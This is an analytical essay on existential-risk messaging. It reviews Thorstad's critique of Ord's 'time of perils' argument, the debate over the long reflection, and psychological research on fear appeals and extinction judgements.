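The r cancels out. When the risk is twice as high, the same proportional cut is twice as likely to save the world, but the future it saves is half as long. Halving the risk from 20 per cent to 10 per cent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century of human life. That is a great deal, but far less than the value of the billion years Ord has in mind. Thorstad notes that cutting the risk by a trillionth would gain a trillionth of a century's value, and that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

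He tries several ways to restore the enormous stakes. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20 per cent a century, but about five million v when it is 0.02 per cent, so growth raises the stakes far more for optimists than for pessimists. An action that cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would gain only five-ninths of v at a 20 per cent risk, and even a 90 per cent cut in every century would gain only 45v.

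What does work is Ord's story, in which the danger passes. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after Sagan's phrase. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a low level for good. Leaving out a small term worth less than v, the gain from cutting this century's risk is

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × the value of the safe future

The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10 per cent cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

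| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The stakes are high only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of the year. The first should make a great effort to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the days she has.

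A frightening estimate doesn't always weaken the case for action. In Thorstad's formula, a higher risk during the dangerous period makes the same proportional cut more valuable as long as r is below 1/N. With two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent a century, a 10 per cent cut is worth about 160v if the danger is 20 per cent a century, but only about 20v if it is 2 per cent. Pessimism weakens the case when it extends to the centuries after the dangerous period. Ord is gloomy about this century and hopeful about the long run, which is about the only combination that supports his conclusion, so he needs the hope for his argument as well as his tone.

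### Will the risk fall?

People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, so on the face of it they should expect the danger to grow.

Ord gives some reasons for expecting otherwise. A generation that works out how to manage existential risk, or builds a good institution for doing so, also helps later generations, so steady effort could steadily lower the risk. The number of dangerous technologies may also be limited, in which case people will eventually stop discovering new ones. And he thinks the world is now connected enough to build global institutions, unlike five centuries ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic.

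He also expects attitudes to change. He told Wiblin and colleagues that environmentalism and animal welfare went from the margins to the centre of ordinary morality within about a generation. He recalled that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the environmental movement's start. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, said these examples made her more worried, because factory farming and climate change had both got worse while more people came to care about them. Ord replied that Britain had improved its standards for farm animals and had gone for stretches of the previous summer without burning any coal, but he accepted that winning the moral argument is only half the job. Koehler's point is strong, because existential risk has the same free-rider problem as climate change and fewer visible victims.

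Thorstad thinks Ord's appeal to growing wisdom is short on detail. He takes unity as an example. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect and might take the risk up to twenty times as seriously. That would be real progress, but he thinks the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Governments could also become more patient by giving future generations a formal voice, as some have begun to do, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

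Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously, and counts it among the best arguments for the time of perils. As people get richer, another holiday or a bigger car adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose if everything ends, so a rich society should put a growing share of its effort into safety. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, risk may go on rising for several centuries before it falls towards zero. Thorstad's main objection is that the danger in the model comes from how much people consume. That fits climate change, but Ord is much more afraid of engineered pandemics and AI, which come from what people know how to build. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. And Aschenbrenner assumes that society spends its resources in the best possible way, but it plainly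 does not do so on extinction risk.

Another popular hope is to settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's figures they make up a tiny part of the total risk. A terrorist's virus could reach Mars on the same ships as the settlers. The distances between stars might offer more protection, but settling many star systems will take many thousands of years, and the danger has to end much sooner.

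Thorstad leaves AI out of his reply, except to note an argument that it might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks. This is a big gap, because AI makes up more than half of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk this century. Ord describes the arrival of machines more intelligent than humanity as a transition that people may or may not survive in control of their future. If that is right, much of this century's risk is risk people face only once. That supports the idea that risk will fall, but only if the transition ends well and AI doesn't make weapons easier to build.

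### Acting on a hope that may be wrong

Wiblin suggested in the interview that one need not be confident that risk will fall. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 50 per cent, 2 per cent or one in a million, the figures Ord then supplied. Humanity would last about 2 centuries in the first case, about 50 in the second and about a million in the third, so nearly all of the expected future comes from the safest case. This would still be true if the safest case had a probability of only 1 per cent, because it would contribute 10,000 centuries to the average and the others fewer than 50 between them.

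This is a decent answer to Thorstad. Someone who thinks lasting safety is unlikely can still have good reason to work as if it were possible, because her work would matter most if it were. Ord said the argument could well be right but was not central to his book. It is also awkward for a communicator, because asking people to act on an unlikely scenario for its enormous benefits is close to the style of argument that Ord has criticised for leaving many people cold.

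Thorstad accepts that some ways of reducing existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive now. Preventing an engineered pandemic, for example, would save living people whatever happens in the far future. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more important than fighting poverty or disease, which people can reject while still supporting the work.

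Thorstad calculated what a reduction in existential risk is worth. He did not measure anybody's enthusiasm for it, although Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports that, according to his models, greater pessimism makes us less enthusiastic about reducing the risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) comes a little closer to behaviour. It presents an economic model in which the risk of dying early, or of the whole species dying out, makes people prefer to consume now. Having children can partly make up for one's own death, because someone is left to enjoy what one has saved, but it is no help against extinction. The risk of extinction therefore always makes people in the model more impatient, and according to the paper's title it weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. Both results are theoretical, and real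 people may react to a forecast of doom by saving less, protesting or not believing it.

### Ten thousand years of thinking

The second promise is the long reflection. The best reason for it is that clever and serious people have often been badly wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who devoted much of his life to ethics and still defended slavery. Future generations will probably find something we do just as appalling. Normally they could correct it, but they might not be able to if we had already sent self-copying machines to other galaxies or redesigned the human body according to our mistaken values.

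Ord has centuries in mind for the long reflection, but MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion suggested something like a million years. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes long passages from *The Precipice*. In them, Ord wants people to be confident about the "broad shape" of what they are aiming at before they take each bold and possibly irreversible step, but he does not ask for all change to stop.

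Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that people would have to take many of those steps just to get there. Permanently removing the threat of nuclear war might require a global government, or one power with all the nuclear weapons. Either would be a momentous political choice of the kind that the reflection is supposed to consider first. MacAskill allows that the participants might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether to do so is surely one of the main questions they would have to discuss. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that treating security and reflection as separate stages may therefore make no sense, if each way of making the world safer also closes off some of its options.

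Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks the proposal misunderstands how irreversible change happens. It usually comes from a great many people making similar small choices, rather than from one grand decision, and after a few decades it is too hard to reverse. Towns around the world were reshaped around the car, for example, because families bought cars and shops moved to where people could park, not because a parliament voted for it. To prevent that sort of change for centuries, someone would have to control what ordinary people do every day. Hanson argues that this would take far stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and could fairly be called "world government".

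Ord himself is wary of world government. He fears that a single point of control could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values permanently, and he guesses that existential security needs only the minimum of binding rules required to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This addresses the claim that safety requires a world state, but it doesn't really address Hanson's objection, because rules that stop a country from making a plague would not stop it from launching a fleet to the stars during the long reflection.

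It would also be tempting to launch one. Stocker argues that if the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain enough, not waiting would be selfishly rational. Everyone else would know this and have more reason to go early. Ten thousand years is also about 500 generations, and each would have to hold back for people further from it in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could keep the reflection going.

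If a long reflection did take hold, Hanson worries that nobody would be able to end it. People who had grown up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending it took a strong consensus, a small group could block the change forever. By Ord's definition that might itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have lost most of the futures open to it. Stagnation on this scale has a precedent, since prehistoric people lived for tens of thousands of years with little visible change in their tools, but as far as anyone knows they were not holding back inventions they already had.

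Stocker thinks the best defence is that the reflection might be very short. On one estimate, all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and a computer the size of a planet could do 10⁴² in a second. But people would first have to decide to build such a machine. He also doubts that moral philosophy is a calculation with a single answer, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that good values can conflict in ways that can't be resolved. Athens gave many of its citizens a say in government and Sparta demanded discipline and service, and no amount of thinking will produce a city with all the virtues of both.

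### What is left of the long reflection

Ord had conceded a good deal of this in his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues. When Koehler asked whether the long reflection would just turn into politics, Ord agreed that political debate is very poor at the moment, but said he was describing what humanity would do if it could act as a single agent. He thought it was a serious question how close the real world could come to that. If people had values that no argument could reconcile, he said, they should look for the best compromise. He also pointed out that philosophers and novelists already discuss ideal futures in relative peace, because nobody can yet carry out the conclusions.

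This proposal is more modest and more believable. It asks people to start thinking early and to be very slow about a few enormous decisions. MacAskill moved in the same direction in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), treating the long reflection as an ideal to approximate and doubting that it would ever happen in full. But if the long reflection becomes a general habit of caution rather than a stage of history, Ord's plan loses some of the tidiness that made it such a good story.

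Some of Hanson's opponents blame the disagreement on his values. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter says that Hanson does not particularly want a future that is good by present human standards, so he has little reason to want a process designed to produce one. That may explain why Hanson is relaxed about the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the long reflection could work.

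Other writers sympathize with the aim but object to the method. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that the long reflection treats a shortage of thinking time as the main problem, when the deeper problem is that human beings themselves are not safe. A fanatic given a thousand years to think may learn more and still be a fanatic. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* asks whether an extra hour of work might do more good spent on planning for reflection than on preventing extinction through AI safety. The writer does not yet endorse any of the essay's conclusions, but taking the question seriously means doubting Ord's view that reflection can wait.

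### Surviving and then choosing badly

Koehler raised another possibility, that humanity survives but does the wrong thing with its future. Ord would call this a failure to achieve our potential rather than an existential catastrophe, because there is no moment at which people lose the chance to turn back. They could turn back but never do, and the potential is gradually lost over millions of years. Wiblin thought an outcome far short of the best was much more likely than not, and found it a little odd that people paid it so little attention.

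MacAskill has since made it a main subject of his work. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, he argues that improving the future may matter at least as much as ensuring that humanity survives. If, for illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a typical surviving future is a tenth as good as the best possible one, the expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Removing all the remaining risk would raise it to 10 per cent, while leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent.

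These figures don't show that the second task is feasible, and it is probably much harder. Ord can also reply that only people alive now can secure the future, while later generations can work out what to do with it. But MacAskill's argument does weaken the hopeful story's link between safety and a splendid future. Reaching safety would give people the chance of such a future, and he thinks they could easily miss it.

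### Whose potential?

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argues that the most influential way of studying existential risk depends on a "techno-utopian" outlook, which most people do not share. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to be able to study human extinction without adopting a particular view of the ideal society. The philosopher Émile Torres made a fiercer version of this criticism in an essay for *Aeon* the same year. Torres argued that when writers such as Ord and Bostrom talk of humanity's potential, they mean a future of enhanced humans spreading through space, and that the prospect of something so valuable can make present suffering look trivial.

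The worry has some basis in the definitions. Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Thorstad quotes, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and somebody has to decide what is desirable. Suppose a woman hopes people will stay on Earth, live simply and never alter their children's genes. If everyone settled permanently into that way of life, she would think humanity had succeeded. But someone using Ord's or Bostrom's definition might have to call the same outcome a catastrophe if the best possible future involves thousands of inhabited worlds.

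Ord tried to avoid prescribing a utopia. He told Wiblin and colleagues that stories of a shockingly different future repel many people, and that nobody has to create an alien world if they think it would be worse. So he described what he called lower bounds, such as better art, happier lives and friendships "less marred by untimely deaths". In one example, people carry the Earth's living things to another planet as the sun expands, and Wiblin remarked that it was hard to imagine anything more conservative. The long reflection also postpones the choice of a final goal, and Ord's arguments from the present and the past do not depend on any interest in space.

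This answers much of the criticism but not all of it. Ord said in the same conversation that transforming humanity into something new might turn out even better, "all the better" if so, and that he had taken it slowly partly to keep his audience with him. A suspicious reader could conclude that he is modest only in his presentation. It seems fairer to say that his idea of potential allows for many futures but is not neutral. It treats every option that humanity permanently gives up as a possible loss, and some people, like the woman who wants a simple life, think humanity ought to give up some options.

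### What a campaigner can honestly promise

The hopeful leaflet about man-made plagues in the opening section said that humanity could have millions of generations ahead of it. There is good evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for that long, but the evidence that people could last that long is weaker than it sounds. If natural risk were at Ord's upper limit of one in 10,000 a century, humanity would survive it for about a million years on average, or only some 40,000 generations. To reach millions of generations at that level of risk, people would have to protect themselves from natural disasters as well as from one another. The leaflet can still fairly say that humanity could last that long, but not that it will.

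The leaflet ended with the claim that if governments pay for real safeguards, "we can get past this danger". This is a reasonable hope for one kind of plague over the next few decades, and the campaigner can support it by naming the safeguards. But it goes well beyond the evidence if applied to existential risk in general. Mathematically, humanity could survive indefinitely if the risk fell fast enough. Whether it will is a guess about politics and technology, and Ord finds such a fall plausible while Thorstad does not. The campaigner could more accurately write that safeguards would lower the chance of a plague, protect people alive today and keep a long future possible.

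She can leave out the long reflection, which is the least secure part of Ord's plan. A government can spend more than $1.4 million a year on a treaty against biological weapons without first deciding what the best long-term future for humanity would be.

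## What fear-appeal experiments found

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s. Most of these messages are about health, where people can usually do something to protect themselves. One of the best-known experiments used messages about tetanus, a dangerous infection that a vaccine prevents.

In the 1960s, Howard Leventhal, a social psychologist at Yale, wondered how to get more students to come for the free tetanus injections at the university's health centre. According to Anecdote, a company that retells research as stories for businesses, he made two booklets with the same information about the vaccination, one describing the disease dispassionately and the other dramatically. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) also varied the advice, giving some students a general recommendation to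 get the injection and others a specific plan for getting it.

Fear improved the students' attitudes to the injection and strengthened their stated intention to get one, but the level of fear had no effect on how many did. Students with the specific plan got the injection significantly more often. Leventhal and colleagues concluded that some level of fear arousal was still necessary for anyone to act.

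The study became a standard example because it separated what people say from what they do. The frightening booklet did better on the questionnaires, but the plan did more to get people vaccinated. In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach had found that people were more likely to follow dental hygiene advice when the message was less frightening, while other researchers found the opposite or no difference. The tetanus result suggested that researchers could get past this disagreement by paying more attention to what a frightened person is able to do next.

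### Controlling the danger or the fear

Leventhal later proposed that people respond to a frightening message in two ways at once, by trying to control the danger and by trying to control their own fear. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte built on this idea in her extended parallel process model.

Suppose a student reads a leaflet about tetanus. In Witte's model, she first appraises the threat by asking how bad the disease is and whether she could catch it. If it seems mild or remote, she stops there and the leaflet has no effect. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and then appraises efficacy by asking whether the injection works and whether she can get it.

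If she thinks she can protect herself, she controls the danger, perhaps by looking up the clinic's opening hours or deciding to go on Thursday. If she thinks she can't, she is still afraid, so she controls the fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists some ways people do this, such as avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing down the threat.

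Fear drives both responses, so a more frightening leaflet should help readers who feel able to deal with the threat but harm those who feel helpless. Readers don't necessarily feel helpless when a leaflet leaves out the remedy, because they then rely on past experience and what they already believe, and most students already know that vaccines exist.

The tetanus experiment fits the model only partly. As Witte would expect, some fear was necessary, and the plan presumably made the injection seem easier to get. She would also expect the more frightening booklet to produce more injections among students who had the plan, but the level of fear made no difference to action, perhaps because even the milder booklet was frightening enough.

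### The average of 248 samples

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of these experiments, is a meta-analysis, a study that averages the results of many others. It included 127 of the 430 reports considered, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. To be included, an experiment had to compare a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or none, and measure at least one of attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

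Contrary to the common claim that fear appeals are useless, they worked on average, though the effect was small (*d* = 0.29, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). A randomly chosen person who had seen the more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 times in 100.

Some messages worked better than others, as these averages from the meta-analysis show.

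| Kind of fear appeal | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| States that the remedy works or that the audience can carry it out | 0.43 |
| Makes no such statement | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stresses both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 |

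Fear appeals also worked slightly better on women, with *d* rising by about 0.03 for every extra ten percentage points of women in the sample.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall average. Researchers in each experiment assigned people to messages at random, but they didn't choose at random whether to study a one-off or a repeated action. Getting a vaccine differs from exercising regularly in many ways besides frequency. The figure for messages that stress only susceptibility comes from just 20 samples.

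Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average across a group of experiments. Even messages that said nothing about a remedy had a positive average effect, which counts against the strongest version of Witte's theory. But individual results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and chance alone could not plausibly account for all of the variation. Some of the negative results came from smokers, though in samples of only about 50 or 60 people. A campaigner can reasonably expect a typical fear appeal not to backfire, but can't be sure that a particular one won't.

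Making a moderately frightening message more frightening probably adds little to its effect. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate fear, the difference was close to zero (*d* = −0.05), although the confidence interval was wide. One result, attributed to the tetanus study, is an outlier of −2.58. This is odd because the study's abstract reports that fear made no difference to action. Excluding the outlier would move the simple average from about −0.06 to 0.06, which would not change the conclusion.

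A larger problem is that only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of whether the messages frightened people. In those, the messages raised fear a great deal (*d* = 1.00), but they may also have produced disgust or anger, either of which could have persuaded people instead. A message can also frighten people without changing much else. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) combined 13 experiments on driving in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* and found that the messages had a large effect on fear. Yet in Tannenbaum's data, the average effect of fear appeals on driving safety was only 0.11, small enough to be due to chance.

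### Why six studies disagree with 248 samples

In *Threatening communication* (2013), Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok used much stricter criteria. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did, and six studies qualified.

Varying the two independently takes four groups. Suppose a clinic gives leaflets to 400 students, 100 in each group. These invented figures show how many of each group get the injection:

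| | Leaflet gives little reason to think the remedy will work | Leaflet gives good reason to think the remedy will work |
|---|---|---|
| Mild description of the disease | 10 | 10 |
| Frightening description of the disease | 10 | 20 |

Fear appears to double the number of injections with the leaflets in the right-hand column and to have no effect with those in the left-hand column. A researcher who tested only one kind of leaflet would therefore draw the wrong general conclusion about fear. Averaging the two columns gives a gain of five students, which is wrong for both kinds of leaflet.

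Peters and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Increasing the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and increasing efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Giving worried people a remedy they believed in therefore had more than twice the effect of increasing the threat for people who already had one.

This appears to contradict Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found that fear appeals had some effect even without a statement about efficacy, because the two teams measured different things. Most of the samples in the larger review measured only one kind of outcome, often an attitude or an intention. For example, Tannenbaum and colleagues list the tetanus study under attitudes and intentions in their main average, with effects of 0.60 for students who had not been vaccinated before and 0.36 for those who had. The study's finding that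 fear did not affect action therefore doesn't lower that average.

The teams also meant different things by low efficacy. In a full factorial experiment, the researcher deliberately makes one group's efficacy lower than the other's, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any message that didn't mention efficacy. A smoker who reads a warning that doesn't mention quitting may still believe she can quit. The average effect of 0.21 in messages without an efficacy statement may therefore come largely from people who already knew what to do.

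Peters and colleagues asked the better question for a campaigner who wants donations or votes. But they had only six studies, and finding no significant effect among people with low efficacy doesn't prove that there was none. Both meta-analyses found that frightening people works better when they have a remedy they believe in, but they differ on whether it works less well without one or doesn't work at all.

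The argument has become rather entrenched. In 2018, Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues published a paper calling the belief in fear appeals false. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* recounts that they were unconvinced by favourable studies of frightening pictures on cigarette packets, because those studies had not accounted for whether smokers felt able to quit. Critics replied that this was a one-sided reading of the research. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites seven published comments, one co-written by Dolores Albarracín, who was also one of Tannenbaum's co-authors.

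### Does the remedy work, or can I do it?

Albarracín later tried to separate self-efficacy from response efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people, counting only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average effect was 0.31. This is not really a second confirmation of Tannenbaum's 0.29, because both analyses started from the same list of studies and the later one reused more than half of Tannenbaum's samples.

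Fear appeals had a larger average effect when they said the recommended action would work (0.35) than when they didn't address whether it would (0.18). Telling people they were capable of taking the action made no such difference (0.29 with this encouragement and 0.31 without it).

Bigsby and Albarracín then examined the 15 papers in which researchers had varied both the threat and the information about efficacy. Adding information about efficacy to a frightening message had a large effect (*d* = 0.79). The effect did not differ significantly between messages that said only that the remedy worked and those that also said the reader could carry it out. They therefore advise campaigners always to say that the remedy works.

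Self-efficacy may still matter. Only one of the papers varied it separately from response efficacy, and telling people "you can do this" may not convince them. An earlier meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, which included other ways of changing how people see risks, looked at experiments that had changed people's beliefs. The effect was 0.38 where people came to believe more strongly that the remedy would work, and 0.98 where they also came to believe that they could carry it out. Each figure rests on only seven or eight comparisons, but they suggest that people's belief in their own ability is valuable, even if a sentence of encouragement is a poor way to produce it. A specific plan like the one at Yale may be a better way.

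More recent work has not filled the gap in evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 papers, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024, and found only one study of actual vaccination. Researchers are running many more of these experiments, but most are of a kind that can't settle the dispute between Tannenbaum and Peters.

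### Ord's message, element by element

Ord's story contains a threat and a remedy, so Witte's model applies to it fairly directly. The model helps show where the message is strong and where it is likely to fail, but it isn't evidence of how readers of *The Precipice* responded.

**Severity** is the strongest element. Ord makes the future so attractive that some of the book's most hopeful passages also make a catastrophe seem worse. A reader who learns that her descendants could flourish for a billion years has more reason to fear a plague, but she does not learn how to stop one. In Tannenbaum's data, messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

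**Susceptibility** is weaker, because odds for a whole century don't feel personal, but Ord could make more of it. If his one in six were spread evenly over the hundred years, a reader with forty years left to live would have about a 7 per cent chance, or one in fourteen, of seeing an existential catastrophe. Tannenbaum and colleagues quote an example message in which the same figure, for the risk of breast cancer, is followed by "You also run that risk!"

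A campaigner could do the same with Ord's estimate of one in six, but she would have to be careful, because she would be making the threat feel more certain than it is. The risk is probably not spread evenly, and some existential catastrophes would leave the reader alive. Ord's figure is also largely his own judgement, whereas the one in fourteen came from counting cases of a disease.

Bigsby and Albarracín counted a message as supporting **response efficacy** only if it said that the recommended behaviour would produce the desired result, as when a leaflet says that condoms can prevent HIV infection. Ord's general assurance that human action can address the greatest risks doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't name an action. He comes closer when he calls for DNA companies to screen their orders, since a reader can see how that would make it harder to build a plague.

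Ord is least convincing when the remedy he proposes is as sweeping as the threat. A reader could share all of Thorstad's doubts about lasting safety and still believe that DNA screening works, so claims about particular safeguards should be easier to believe as well as to defend.

**Self-efficacy** is the weakest element, because one reader cannot secure humanity's future. A smaller request, such as writing to her representative, raises her self-efficacy but has low response efficacy, since she may be sure that she can write the letter and that it will change nothing. A treaty has high response efficacy, but her self-efficacy is low because she doubts that she can bring one about.

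Ord often treats humanity as a single agent, which may help here. Readers who think of themselves as part of that agent may feel capable as a group of something none of them could do alone, a belief psychologists call collective efficacy. But readers who consider governments' record on climate change may find this belief hard to hold. If the message contains little about how cooperation would come about, Witte's theory implies that they will rely on what they already think of politicians.

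Fear control in a reader of The Precipice might mean putting the book down, joking about the end of the world, or deciding that Ord's one-in-six estimate is made up. The last response is harder to classify as fear control. A smoker who denies that smoking causes cancer can reasonably be called defensive, but someone who doubts Ord's estimate may just have noticed how little evidence there can be for it. An experiment on existential risk shouldn't count every lower estimate as a failure of the message.

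The model suggests that Ord's readers are more likely to need help with the remedy than a more vivid picture of the danger or a more splendid one of the future. His sympathetic reviewers said roughly the same.

### From one injection to a treaty

These results might not apply to a collective problem such as existential risk. About four-fifths of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health, and the typical participant in Tannenbaum's review was a university student in her early twenties.

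The closest evidence in these reviews comes from messages about the environment. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, environmental fear appeals had an average effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight. Tannenbaum's figure for messages about the environment and society was higher, at 0.24, perhaps because that review counted attitudes, which are easier to change. Each figure rests on about a dozen comparisons. They fit the idea that fear is less useful when one person can't remove the danger, but environmental messages differ from cancer leaflets in many other ways. Experiments on climate and extinction messages test the idea more directly.

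A 1965 experiment by Powell, included in Tannenbaum's database, compared threats to different people. The effect on attitudes was 0.84 when the threat was to the listener's family, 0.01 when it was to the nation, and −0.52 when it was to the listener alone. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 people, which is too few to base a campaign on. But the result raises the possibility, which would be cheap to test, that Ord's argument about the people alive today, and especially a reader's own children, would persuade more people than his argument about the species.

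Persuading people may be easier in politics than in health, because supporting more money for the Biological Weapons Convention means ticking a box on a survey, whereas quitting smoking takes months of effort. A campaigner who wants only public support may not need readers to feel personally capable of much. That advantage disappears if she wants them to act, since they may not follow through, like the students who intended to get an injection but didn't go.

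These reviews also contain little about hope in Ord's sense. The closest evidence is research on gain-framed messages, which describe the benefits of following advice, such as staying healthy, instead of the harms of ignoring it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes a meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which gain-framed messages were more persuasive for preventing disease. But the good outcome in these messages is usually that the reader avoids an illness and her life goes on as before. Ord offers a future far better than the present, and hardly any of her own actions will visibly bring it closer, so we can infer little from research on health messages about how she would respond to it.

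The tetanus plan may be the easiest part of this research to apply. *Fear Appeals*, a chapter in an open textbook, explains that accepting a message predicts behaviour better when the behaviour is specific, with a definite context and time. "Help protect humanity's future" specifies neither a context nor a time. A campaigner could ask readers to write to a named representative before a particular budget vote, and give them the address and a few sentences to adapt. She could send half of them the same leaflet without the plan and compare how many letters each group writes. This would measure what readers did, though not whether their letters made anyone safer.

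## Experiments on extinction and climate messages: good futures, cliff edges and hopeful endings

Ord asks people to care about extinction mainly because of the future it would destroy. Psychologists have tested whether hearing about that future changes how bad people think extinction would be. Climate researchers have tested other features of his message, such as the image of a cliff edge and the hopeful ending, in messages about climate change, a danger most people already believe in.

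### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he thought it was between the two wars, because only extinction ends the whole human future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's puzzle experimentally in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the non-extinction case from 99 to 80 per cent, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one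 between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Only 23 per cent of the British participants did so when they read the plain version. People do still care about extinction. In a separate American survey, 78 per cent said it would be bad, and most felt strongly that someone needs to prevent it. But people seem to think mainly about the victims, and a catastrophe that kills four-fifths of humanity already causes most of those deaths.

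Other participants read versions in which the catastrophe struck zebras, or left people infertile instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues expected both changes to draw attention away from the immediate suffering. A third version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and an explanation that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. The utopia version described a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. Humanity would reach this future even after losing 80 per cent of its people.

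The table shows the share of people in each group who found extinction uniquely bad. The Oxford students read only the plain and utopia versions.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except the one for infertility in the American sample.

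This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Ord's appeal to humanity's potential, and the result supports him. Among British participants, though, the reminder that humanity could have a long future raised the figure by 27 points on its own, and the description of utopia added another 26. Writers who are reluctant to describe a utopia can therefore get much of the benefit just by mentioning that long future.

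Besides describing a better future, the utopia version said that humanity would have a long future, while the reminder said only that it *could*. The utopia version also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Either change might have made extinction look worse. Ord can't promise that survivors will have a wonderful future, so a closer test of his message would describe such a future as possible and say that people might still fail to reach it.

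The result could also have been skewed because people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order never answered the main question. At Oxford, 66 per cent of those who read the plain version gave the expected ranking, compared with 85 per cent of those who read about utopia. But if we count everyone who took part, the share of students who found extinction uniquely bad still rises from 24 to 65 per cent, so excluding people doesn't explain the result.

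In the terms of fear-appeal research, the utopia made the threat more severe, but it gave participants no information about how likely extinction is or how to prevent it.

### From "uniquely bad" to a priority

Schubert and colleagues put the same question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Of the 28 who read the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this judgement may motivate people to work on the problem. People could equally learn it after they join the movement, since effective altruists read and discuss Parfit's argument.

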